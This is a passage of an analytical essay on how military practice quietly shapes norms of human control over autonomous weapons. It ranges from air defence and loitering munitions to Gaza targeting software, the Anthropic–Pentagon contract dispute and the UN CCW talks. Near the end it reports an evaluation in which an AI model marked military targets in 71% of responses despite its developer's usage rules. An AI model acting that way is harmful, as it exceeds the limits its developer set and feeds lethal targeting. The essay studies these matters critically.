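4. Few people challenge it on ethical grounds, because it looks technical and hardly anyone outside the army knows about it.
5. It gives content to an open phrase. When a member of parliament asks whether the munition is under "meaningful human control", the ministry describes the brigade's procedure.
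6. Later debate starts from it. The government will sign a treaty only if the wording allows the munitions its army already has.

Bode and Huelss describe the early part of this sequence as a shift from a "logic of consequences", in which people choose an action for its results, to a "logic of appropriateness", in which they choose it because it is the right thing for someone in their position to do. They take this distinction from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. The first brigade skipped the map so that it could hit more radars, but a recruit who arrives two years later skips it because that is how operators work.

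The process starts because armed forces have several reasons to reduce human control. A human decision takes time and needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Machines may also be cheaper than soldiers in the long run. Once one armed force gains an advantage this way, its rivals have a reason to do the same.

The fifth step depends on a widely accepted phrase that few people define. Bode (2025) observes that several international initiatives now recognise the need for sufficient human control as a principle. The principle does not specify how long an operator should look at a screen, so someone inside the armed force has to decide.

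According to Huelss, armed forces sometimes write these ways of working into manuals and training, but more often such practices develop where there are no precise guidelines, or depart from the guidelines that exist. This makes the theory hard to test from documents. If the brigade's manual still requires operators to check the map, a researcher who reads only the manual will miss the norm.

Bode and Huelss's early example is the American use of armed drones against suspected terrorists. They argue that routine use created a new view of acceptable killing, and that arguments about military efficiency became a source of public support. In a 2013 poll they cite, 75% of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US". The poll fits their account but does not show that practice changed anyone's mind, since voters may have approved of such strikes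 from the start. The drone programme was also public enough by 2013 for pollsters to ask about it.

The 2018 article also argues, more ambitiously, that autonomous weapons may themselves set standards that their programmers never intended. Huelss gives an example from intelligence work. SKYNET, an American surveillance programme, used machine learning on data from 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan to find unusual patterns of behaviour. It flagged an Al Jazeera journalist, Ahmad Zaidan, as a possible member of al-Qaeda because of the travel and phone calls he made for his reporting.

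No official had written down that travelling like Zaidan was suspicious, so in that sense the software produced the criterion. But a criterion becomes a norm only when people accept its results as a proper basis for action, and analysts could have dismissed Zaidan's score as an obvious error. Machines can influence what people accept, but the theory does not depend on machines creating norms by themselves.

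### Why this is not customary law

Customary international law also develops from practice, but only when states generally act in a certain way and believe the law requires or allows them to. Procedural norms need not meet either condition.

Suppose five armies let their radar munitions search for nine hours. A court would not find a custom, since five armies are too few for a general practice and their officers may choose nine hours only because the fuel lasts that long. But a sixth army that buys the munition may also buy the manufacturer's training course and learn from it that nine hours is the normal setting.

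Bode and Huelss made a similar point about drones and early autonomous weapons. Very few states had the most advanced systems, and the practices around them fell far short of the requirements for customary international law, yet those practices created a status quo that others found harder to challenge. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Bode and Huelss therefore distinguish a legal order made of rules from a wider normative order, which includes regular practices that nobody has formally agreed to.

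The wider concept lets researchers notice a standard while it is still forming, but such a standard has no legal force. An army can abandon a procedural norm at any time without breaking the law, and a treaty can forbid what the norm allows. In other work, Bode (2023) argues that states could still create legal norms on autonomous weapons if one state or a group of states took the lead. The theory implies that negotiators who start late have more established practice to undo, but it does not imply that they will always fail.

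One of Bode and Huelss's examples is a poor illustration of a norm set without public debate. The United States has justified drone strikes on the grounds that the state where a threat is located is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. Bode and Huelss treat the spread of this formula as a precedent that falls short of customary law. But a government that uses the formula is making a legal argument, which other governments can hear and reject. Air defence is a better example of a norm that nobody states.

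### Phalanx and Aegis

Air-defence systems detect aircraft and missiles by radar, identify which are threats, and direct missiles or guns against them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a SIPRI estimate that 89 states have such systems. In the Second World War, naval gunners still tracked aircraft by hand, even when a new gunsight corrected their aim for the aircraft's movement. Faster aircraft and missiles then left crews less and less time to respond.

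In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with missiles that flew low over the water. The United States later developed Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. By 2017, its makers had produced more than 850 for over twenty states.

Systems of this kind generally have two modes. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch and manages the engagement. In automatic mode, the system detects a target, checks it against limits people set in advance, and fires, while the operator supervises and can abort. Phalanx can work in automatic mode within what the British Ministry of Defence calls "very limited parameters".

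Speed is the main reason for the automatic mode. In a hypothetical attack, a ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. The gun has to open fire when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, so the crew has 15 seconds. If the missile flies twice as fast, they have 7.5 seconds, and several missiles at once leave less time for each. Bode and Watts point out that at such speeds, a rule requiring a human to approve each shot can in effect become a brief chance to veto it.

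Aegis, the combat system that the USS *Vincennes* carried in 1988, has four modes. In their book, Bode and Huelss quote Crootof on the two extremes. In the semi-automatic mode, a human operator controls decisions about lethal force. The "casualty" mode is based on the assumption that the crew can no longer act, and lets Aegis use defensive force by itself.

The casualty mode shows what Aegis may do in an emergency, but not how crews normally work. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that such systems can attack without human intervention in principle, though not currently in practice. Their theory is about what people repeatedly do, so a mode that crews hardly ever use is weak evidence for it, and they need evidence about operators' routine work.

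### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. The catalogue covers close-in weapons such as Phalanx, systems that defend a wider area, and defences against ballistic missiles. They drew on open sources, including earlier datasets, and described how designers had added automated functions to each system over time. They also recorded how quickly each system responds and how many targets it can track or engage at once, as indirect measures of how much control an operator can have.

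They then examined five failures in detail. Three were shootdowns of airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. The other two were the Patriot accidents of 2003.

Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and that their remaining task is minimal yet "impossibly complex". An operator may do nothing for hours, then have seconds to judge whether a computer has misread an aircraft. To judge well, the operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's choice. Bode and Watts found that operators do not always have this knowledge.

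They call such control meaningless in two senses. It may have little effect on a particular attack, and it may have come to mean less over the years through many small changes. The second can happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose reviewers compare each version of a weapon only with the previous one, and accept any upgrade that shortens the operator's decision time by no more than a fifth. If the operator starts with 60 seconds and each upgrade cuts the time by a fifth, about 20 seconds remain after five upgrades and about 6 after ten, though the reviewers never see a large change.

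Specialists in human-machine interaction recognised the problem, and armed forces changed some of their tactics. But Bode and Watts found no fundamental reassessment of whether more automation was desirable. They infer that decades of use have helped create an unspoken norm that a reduced human role is appropriate. In their book, Bode and Huelss call this process "silent norm-making".

The evidence supports some parts of this conclusion better than others. The catalogue can show that the machines became faster and took over more tasks. It is weaker evidence of what crews do, because a system that can track a hundred targets may rarely face more than two. Open sources are also biased. Bode and Watts quote the observation that defence companies exaggerate a product's autonomy in marketing and play it down before bodies such as the UN.

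The accidents reveal more about operators because investigations produce unusually detailed accounts. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, from the European Research Council, reports that Bode observed such crises often led more people to speak up. Her team also compares military systems with similar civilian ones and checks informal conversations against public documents. But accidents are a poor sample of ordinary use, because they show that control can fail badly without showing how often crews correctly stop a launch.

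Acceptance is the hardest part to establish, because Bode and Watts describe the norm as one that policymakers understand but do not state. They infer it partly from the absence of serious opposition. That absence clearly reflects a norm only if people approve of the practice, and they may instead have never heard of it or see no better way to stop a missile.

### How existing weapons entered the debate

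Statements about these systems are more direct evidence. In November 2014, Lord Astor told Parliament that in British operations a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. Humans also acquired the targets, except with a small number of defensive systems such as Phalanx, which still needed a human to authorise the release.

This is hard to reconcile with an automatic mode in which the operator can only abort. Both descriptions can be true if British crews did not use that mode, or if "authorise" includes switching it on. In the second case, practice had given "authorise" a meaning most listeners would not expect.

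In a 2020 document about its proposed treaty, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Its reasons were that they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, that they attack munitions and not people, and that a human can override them.

Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, examines how such practices interact with the UN talks. She argues that designing weapons, training people to use them and operating them has produced a view that a reduced human role in specific decisions is "appropriate" and "normal". She finds that participants in the talks have ignored this view, distanced themselves from it or acknowledged it with approval, but have not scrutinised it.

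The strict British definition of an autonomous system could be an example of distancing, because it covers no existing weapon and so limits the debate to future ones. The Campaign's remark about Phalanx looks like approval. The two responses come from opposing sides, but both leave the operator's actual role largely unexamined.

Horowitz and Scharre went further by building their definition of meaningful human control from weapons that people already accepted. This is the last step of the mechanism, in which debate starts from practice, but they took it openly and gave their reasons. Practice can therefore shape a norm through public argument as well as without it. There was also some early public debate about air defence, though not much. In 2012, Human Rights Watch described Phalanx and Iron Dome, noted that operators might have only seconds to override them, and called for more research.

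### Is a habit a norm?

People can do something every day without thinking that they ought to. Most staff in an office may eat lunch at noon, but nobody criticises a colleague who eats at one. A habit becomes a norm when members of a group treat departures from it as mistakes. If crews approve targets quickly only because they are tired or short of time, they share a habit rather than a standard.

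Some of the theory's vocabulary blurs this difference. Huelss describes normal action as statistically average behaviour and says that procedural norms emerge from it. Bode pairs the words as "normativity/normality" but gives them separate meanings. Normativity concerns ideas of what ought to happen and what is just, while normality is the impression of ordinariness that repetition creates.

The Patriot case can answer part of this objection. Instructors taught the procedure and the inquiry judged the crew by it, so it was a norm inside the organisation, which expected people to follow it and protected those who did.

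But clearing the crew does not show that anyone thought the procedure gave them enough control, because an inquiry can excuse soldiers for following a bad rule. Officers may dislike a one-minute decision but see no alternative. This attitude would still affect later debate, though less strongly than a belief that one minute is right. The two attitudes should lead to different decisions when circumstances change. If a better radar gives crews three minutes instead of one, officers who regretted the short limit will let them use the extra time to check, while officers who think one minute is right will not.

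### Are anti-missile weapons a special case?

A defender of the Phalanx gun can argue that people accept it for reasons unrelated to habit. A missile carries no passengers, the ship will be hit if the gun does not fire, and no human can aim the gun fast enough. People who had never seen such a weapon might accept it for these reasons. The speed of missiles would then explain both why navies use the automatic mode and why nobody objects to it, without the practice having influenced opinion.

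The Campaign's three reasons support this reading, because they limit what follows from accepting Phalanx. The original radar munition searches open country that includes a public road, attacks a crewed truck, and has no override. Someone could therefore accept Phalanx and reject the munition for the same reasons. The American directive makes a similar distinction, since its exemption for supervised defence covers only weapons that target objects.

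Bode and Watts have two good replies. First, all five of the accidents they examine involved aircraft with people on board, so the claim that air defence systems merely destroy munitions leaves out the cases in which control mattered most. Second, a weapon that states accept for defence against missiles can acquire other targets. The Russian arms exporter advertises an upgraded naval gun, the AK-630M-2, as able to fire at enemy soldiers and firing points on the shore, though this does not show that anyone has used it automatically against people.

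These replies show that acceptance of Phalanx is not a safe guide to every air-defence system. But the theory can explain a weapon like the radar munition only if acceptance has spread from defensive weapons to offensive ones, and the replies do not establish that it has. Establishing this would require evidence that designers, commanders or diplomats relied on the defensive precedent when they accepted less control elsewhere.

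### When does practice fail to set a norm?

Armed forces try many things that never become standard. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that some procedural norms work against autonomy. Military organisations depend on control, and the United States cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes after spending heavily on them. Bode and Huelss quote an analyst who found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". They still expect the pressures for autonomy to prevail.

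The theory is difficult to refute because it can attribute an army's adoption of an autonomous weapon to a procedural norm of efficiency, and its cancellation of the weapon to a procedural norm of control. Bode and Huelss present their 2018 article as the outline of a research programme, so it need not predict every outcome. But a complete theory would have to specify in advance which norm will prevail, perhaps according to how fast the threat is, how visible mistakes are, or whether a rival already has the weapon.

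The choice of cases adds to the difficulty, because air defence is a field where automation survived for decades. A fair test would include weapons for which armed forces gave control back to people, as the Royal Air Force did when it had its Brimstone missiles modified for Afghanistan. In that case, the rules of engagement changed the practice, as the older theories would expect.

Bode and Huelss's argument would be weaker if a treaty or national law set a demanding standard of control and led armed forces to redesign the systems they already had, with no exemption for familiar weapons. It would also be weaker if states used Phalanx for decades but still refused to let offensive weapons attack with so little supervision. The use of Phalanx would then have justified an exception without changing the general standard.

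Researchers could also look at timing. If the theory is right, a state's view of adequate control should become less demanding after its forces have used automated systems for some years, and its officials should cite existing procedures as a reason. If the official view changed before the weapons arrived, or never changed, another cause would be more likely. States that buy such weapons may already have been more tolerant of autonomy, so researchers would have to follow the same states over time. They would also need training records and interviews with crews, because operators can learn to spend less time checking while the ministry's public definition stays the same.

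## What are current wars, tests and contracts making normal?

Bode and Huelss based their argument on air defence, where they could study decades of practice. Newer weapons and software may be setting standards of control now, but the evidence about them is more uneven. It comes from court papers, official statements, named investigators, anonymous soldiers and companies with products to sell.

Makers' claims need particular care, as the Turkish Kargu-2 attack drone shows. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) recounts a UN expert panel's finding that forces affiliated with the Libyan government used the drone in Libya in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator performs every mission in full, yet it had earlier advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". STM has therefore itself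 claimed that the drone has an autonomous mode, but it disputes the panel's finding that the drone was used autonomously.

### Loitering munitions with a spare mode

At least 15 armed forces have loitering munitions. Bode and Watts examined a selection designed for use against people. These can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Unless someone sets tighter limits, a munition with a 50-kilometre range can reach about 7,850 square kilometres around its launch point, nearly 80 times the area of the radar munition's box.

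Most manufacturers say that a human stays in or on the loop. Many also hint that their munitions could attack without one, an ability Bode calls a latent capability. If only a software setting prevents such attacks, an armed force could remove the need for an operator's approval without buying a new weapon.

Bode expects that armed forces with this capability may eventually use it, but the Aegis "casualty" mode shows that such a capability can remain reserved for emergencies.

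### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

Ukraine provides stronger evidence of actual use. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses drones that can carry out part of an attack autonomously, because Russian jamming disrupts remote control. In a common version, an operator picks a target on the screen, and the drone tracks and steers into it even if the link fails.

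If jamming cuts the link when such a drone is 400 metres from a truck and flying at 20 metres per second, nobody can stop the attack for the next 20 seconds. This loss of control is much smaller than the one during the radar munition's two-hour search.

A drone that only finishes an attack on a truck chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon system, because it does not select the target. It would be one if it could pick another vehicle after losing the truck behind a building. The two kinds of drone might differ only in their software, and a video of a successful strike would not show which kind the crew had used.

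The first version implies a standard in which a person chooses each target but may be unable to call off the attack at the end. But if the enemy jams the link 4 kilometres from the target, the drone flies without operator control for 200 seconds, and the truck is more likely to have moved out of sight. Developers then have a reason to let the drone search for it, and later perhaps for any similar truck.

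Soldiers, officials and companies make these choices together. In April 2023, Ukraine set up a state initiative, Brave1, to connect its armed forces with technology firms and speed up development and testing in operations. The forces and firms work fast because an enemy can learn to counter a new system within months. Many other states now treat Ukraine as a model for adopting military AI quickly. If they copy its drones, they may also copy its rule for lost links, which Ukraine adopted while fighting for its survival.

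### Software that proposes targets in Gaza

Bode argues that decision-support systems affect human control even though a person formally decides on each strike, because software does part of the analysis at several stages, from sorting intelligence to suggesting courses of action. An officer who approves a target may never see the people or buildings that the software ranked lower, or the information it left out. Besides automation bias, she warns of "action bias", a tendency to prefer acting to waiting.

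The best-known example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used in the Gaza war to mark people as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported its use in the Israeli magazine *+972* in April 2024, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The Guardian's *"The machine did it coldly"* (2024) put the number of people marked at 37,000.

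The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described its software as a tool that helps analysts compare sources of intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The army therefore acknowledges using software in targeting, but the claim that targets were approved in 20 seconds comes from anonymous testimony. Both accounts could be partly true if the army required analysts to examine each target independently and some units stopped doing it properly.

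One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check a list of 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour per name, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or more than 2,300 shifts. The army may not have checked every name in the same way, and not every name on the list led to a strike. But unless commanders assign many more analysts or shorten the list, its length limits how carefully anyone can check each name.

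According to the Global Challenges Foundation, supporters say that such software could reduce casualties and make targeting more accurate, while critics fear that its speed will lead to violations of the law. The same software could do either, because an analyst could use it to check a doubtful target against more sources or to approve more targets in the same time.

### Maven and the war in Iran

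Armed forces can also buy a way of working along with the software. According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk*, Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026 for the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. Maven grew out of a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and its advertised functions include helping to identify military targets. The US military and NATO's Allied Command Operations already use it.

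Poland's defence minister, whose government is the buyer, said that the armed forces would keep all the servers and data and "hold all the tools and all the keys". Even if this assurance is correct, keeping the servers does not determine how the software ranks targets or how much evidence it shows beside each one. Polish commanders can set their own rules for approval, but their officers will apply those rules on screens that a supplier designed.

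AI is harder to connect with particular strikes in Iran. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a court order stating that the US defence department had used Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, in connection with military operations since 2024. The judges also described AI as vital technology "during an active military conflict". These statements show that the department relied on AI, but not that software proposed a particular target in Iran.

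NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* says that US missiles reportedly hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli offensive, killing more than 150 people, most of them schoolchildren. The school stood beside a military compound. NDTV does not attribute the strike to AI. To link the strike to AI, investigators would need to know who or what proposed the target, how old the images were, and who checked them.

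The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which could mean a check of 20 seconds or of two hours.

### What a purchase order decides

Officials can decide the human role in a weapon before it exists. Goussac and Boulanin divide military procurement into six phases: assessing needs, writing technical requirements, looking for suppliers, choosing one, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. SIPRI (2026) told delegates to the UN expert group that during procurement, states conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

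Suppose the army wants a version of the radar munition with a video link, and requires one operator to supervise eight munitions, each of which must strike within 12 seconds of finding a match. The operator then has six seconds for each match if two munitions find one at once, and three seconds if four do.

Lawyers who later review the prototype can reject it or restrict where forces may use it. But giving the operator more time would require slower strikes or more crews, and perhaps a new contract. The official who wrote "eight" and "12 seconds" may have considered only cost and the need to hit trucks before they escaped.

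In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. A force with 1,000 drones needs 1,000 operators if each person controls one, but only 50 if each supervises 20. If the Pentagon buys thousands of drones without adding thousands of operators, each drone will have to do more by itself, even if nobody writes this down as a policy on human control. The public announcement described what the Pentagon wanted to buy, but not how crews would supervise each drone.

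By the time senior officials review an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, the people who want it may already have settled on the speed and numbers they need. The reviewers can still refuse it, but part of the armed forces may have planned for it by then.

Pressure for speed makes early choices more important. The F-35 fighter went from concept in the mid-1990s to first delivery in 2011. Representatives of the defence companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take only weeks or months. Some suppliers continuously update the AI they provide as a service, so the contract has to specify which updates require new tests.

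Goussac and Boulanin think faster procurement could also strengthen control. They want officials to write requirements for responsible use at the start and to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, test methods and records. Contracts can then require suppliers to prove that their products meet these standards.

Researchers who drew on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments when they speed up purchases. Their evidence shows where officials can set the human role, but it does not show that faster purchasing has so far reduced that role.

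### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits through its contract. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the court's *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025, the defence department used Claude Gov, a set of models whose safeguards differ from those of the civilian versions.

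The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes the negotiations as Anthropic presented them to the court. In September 2025, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he considers today's most advanced AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military must make operational decisions and said his exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

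The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating its military policy. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who could rule out these uses.

On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with foreign adversaries. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Hegseth relied on two laws, which led to two court cases.

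In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Her order still allows the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorised uses. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that its motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa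 Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. So in late November, only one of the two designations was still in force.

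### What OpenAI agreed to, and who should decide

OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, published an account of its Pentagon contracts on 8 July. According to that account, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI allows "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and none for mass domestic surveillance. If this is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it rejected from Anthropic.

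How similar the restrictions are depends on the contracts' exact terms. A ban that applied only where the law or Pentagon policy already required human control would add little to those rules. The word "direct" could also be read to cover a model that steers a drone but not one that ranks targets for the drone's operator. Similarly, Anthropic's two exceptions could allow software that proposes targets for a person to approve, since a ban on autonomous warfare need not cover it.

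One argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their models' weaknesses and may refuse to sell a product for a task it cannot do reliably. But Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. A commander would have reason to worry if software might refuse a task halfway through an operation. Company executives are also not accountable to voters, and can loosen their limits as easily as they set them.

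A written limit also needs enforcement. According to NDTV, Anthropic announced rules on 8 October 2026 that bar customers from using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software. But when the evaluation firm Vals AI asked Claude Opus 5.5 to mark military targets in simulated drone images, the model marked at least one target in 71% of its responses, and no automatic filter blocked the requests. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

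The two courts ruled on free speech and procurement law, and neither had to decide how much human control a weapon needs. The public argument began after negotiators had drafted the competing terms. The table compares the standards that these cases imply.

| Practice | Human role it implies | Who chose it | Public debate beforehand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munitions with a latent autonomous mode | An operator approves attacks, but a setting could remove this step | Makers and armed forces | General UN talks on autonomy | Makers' claims; a disputed UN finding |
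| Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after losing their link | A person picks the target but may be unable to abort | Ukrainian forces, officials and developers | General UN talks; none known on this rule | Named researchers |
| Target-proposing software in Gaza | A check of seconds, or an independent examination | The Israeli army | None known | Unnamed officers; the army disputes their account |
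| AI support for US operations during the Iran war | A human in the loop, with no stated minimum check | The Pentagon | None known on the length of checks | Official statements; role in particular strikes not established |
| Large US drone purchases | Possibly few operators for many drones | The Pentagon | Congress debates defence budgets | Official announcement |
| Pentagon demand for "all lawful uses" | Whatever law and Pentagon policy require | Defence department leaders | None known on this contract term | Court papers |
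| Limits set by Anthropic and OpenAI | No fully autonomous weapons using their models | Company executives | None known | Court papers and company statements |

### Practices that tighten control

Armed forces can also make stricter habits routine. Bode's AutoPractices project collects specialists' suggestions for how to do this. It defines human agency as the capacity to foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may be able to act but has hardly any time to deliberate.

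Nadibaidze's map of practices recommends that users of software that proposes targets be able to compare its output with other intelligence and challenge it, and that human decisions not be reduced to a veto or nominal approval. The specialists also suggest limits on speed, except against urgent threats such as incoming missiles, and one recommends "tactical patience". An army could limit speed by capping how many targets the software may propose in a shift.

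Some of the suggestions are hard to apply to drones under jamming. The map calls for a continuous connection between a system and its operators, which jamming is meant to break.

The map recommends that armed forces refuse to buy systems whose behaviour users cannot understand and predict. It also suggests limiting how long they may use a system before testing it again. One specialist proposes a contract clause that would let users demand changes at no extra cost if "concept drift reduces meaningful human control". Concept drift means that conditions have changed from those the software learned from, for example because enemy crews have begun to disguise radar trucks as ordinary lorries.

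Such a clause would give the buyer a right to restore control, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep a supplier's right to refuse certain uses. To be enforceable, it would have to define a loss of control in measurable terms. For example, it could require the supplier to fix the munition's software or display if operators caught fewer than 80% of the errors testers planted in a monthly exercise.

Bode also wants armed forces to state what each person is supposed to achieve, such as correcting the system's mistakes, stopping it in an emergency or bearing responsibility. An operator with six seconds might manage an emergency stop but could not check whether the intelligence behind a target was wrong. If armed forces want both, they have to give him more time or have someone else check the intelligence before launch.

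## What have states agreed on human control at the United Nations?

No treaty requires an operator to check a target or sets a minimum time for doing so. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so much of their dispute over autonomous weapons has been about finding wording that no government would block.

### From guiding principles to a draft

Many delegations welcomed "meaningful human control" in 2014, but it did not become the agreed term. In 2019, the parties instead affirmed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people stay responsible for using them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Interaction between people and machines may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but the principles set no minimum for it. Later drafts drew on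 the principles, according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point.

In December 2021, the CCW's review conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023, the parties asked more specifically for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. Governments that opposed a treaty could therefore help with the drafting without conceding that there should be one.

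The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. He described the process to a preparatory meeting in September 2026, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides a machine-made transcript of the meeting. Over three years, delegates had spent 30 days in formal meetings and held many informal consultations.

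### The draft of December 2025

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons systems comply with international law. Human Rights Watch (2025) had earlier treated this phrase as a concept related to meaningful human control. The text had only provisional consensus, so any state could reopen a passage until the group had agreed on everything.

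"Context-appropriate" left open when a person has to act. In 2025, the chair had asked delegates whether the term allowed for indirect control, exercised before the weapon selects a target, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts. The December text did not answer this directly, but it listed five measures through which states should ensure judgement and control:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations
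- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- no significant changes by the weapon to its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" a mechanism with which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects

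The radar munition could satisfy all five. It has one target profile, one warhead, a ten-kilometre box and a two-hour limit, and it does not learn. The words "and/or" mean that self-destruction after two hours could replace a radio link, so the munition could comply even if nobody could call off its dive.

The draft's prohibitions would be harder to satisfy. They covered weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law of war requires. A commander who knows that the public road is closed can anticipate the munition's effects fairly well, but if she has no idea how many people are using the road, she cannot, and the launch would be prohibited even though the munition had passed on all five measures.

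### Which weapons the 2026 report covers

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two earlier drafts, from 7 July and 3 September. According to Human Rights Watch, the chair proposed on the last day to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

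Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system. Before its adoption, the chair explained how the group understood the paragraph, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. A weapon's purpose or primary function does not matter, and the group had considered proposals based on those criteria but did not adopt them.

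This reading makes it harder to escape the rules by promising to use a weapon cautiously. If an army buys a loitering munition with an autonomous mode but always has an operator approve the target, the munition would probably still meet the characterisation, because it can select and engage targets by itself. The same is probably true of a ship's gun with an automatic mode, such as Phalanx. But the characterisation only determines which weapons the other paragraphs apply to, and does not prohibit any. The December version had also left room for states to exclude certain types of system later.

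The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. It does not include a category within which the weapon selects what to attack. The American directive makes a similar distinction.

The commander of the radar munition has chosen a category, one model of radar vehicle, so her munition falls within the characterisation. If scouts had found a convoy of four radar trucks and she had sent four munitions against it, she could argue that those munitions fell outside the characterisation. Colombia wanted future work to build on the chair's explanation as well as the report. That would help prevent a later dispute, since a government might otherwise claim that "all enemy radars in this province" is a specific group.

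### Control and human judgement

The adopted report refers to control and human judgement, whereas the December draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States had argued for the shorter phrase. According to a United Nations transcript of an earlier debate, the Republic of Korea supported it and complained that the existing term was long and complex.

The order of the words could matter, because "human" naturally describes both nouns in "human judgement and control" but clearly describes only the judgement in "control and human judgement". Under the second wording, a government could argue that a timer or a geographical limit in the software provides the control. France, however, told the preparatory meeting that the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over these systems. Most delegations there spoke as if both judgement and control belonged to people,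 which makes the narrower reading difficult, though not impossible, to defend.

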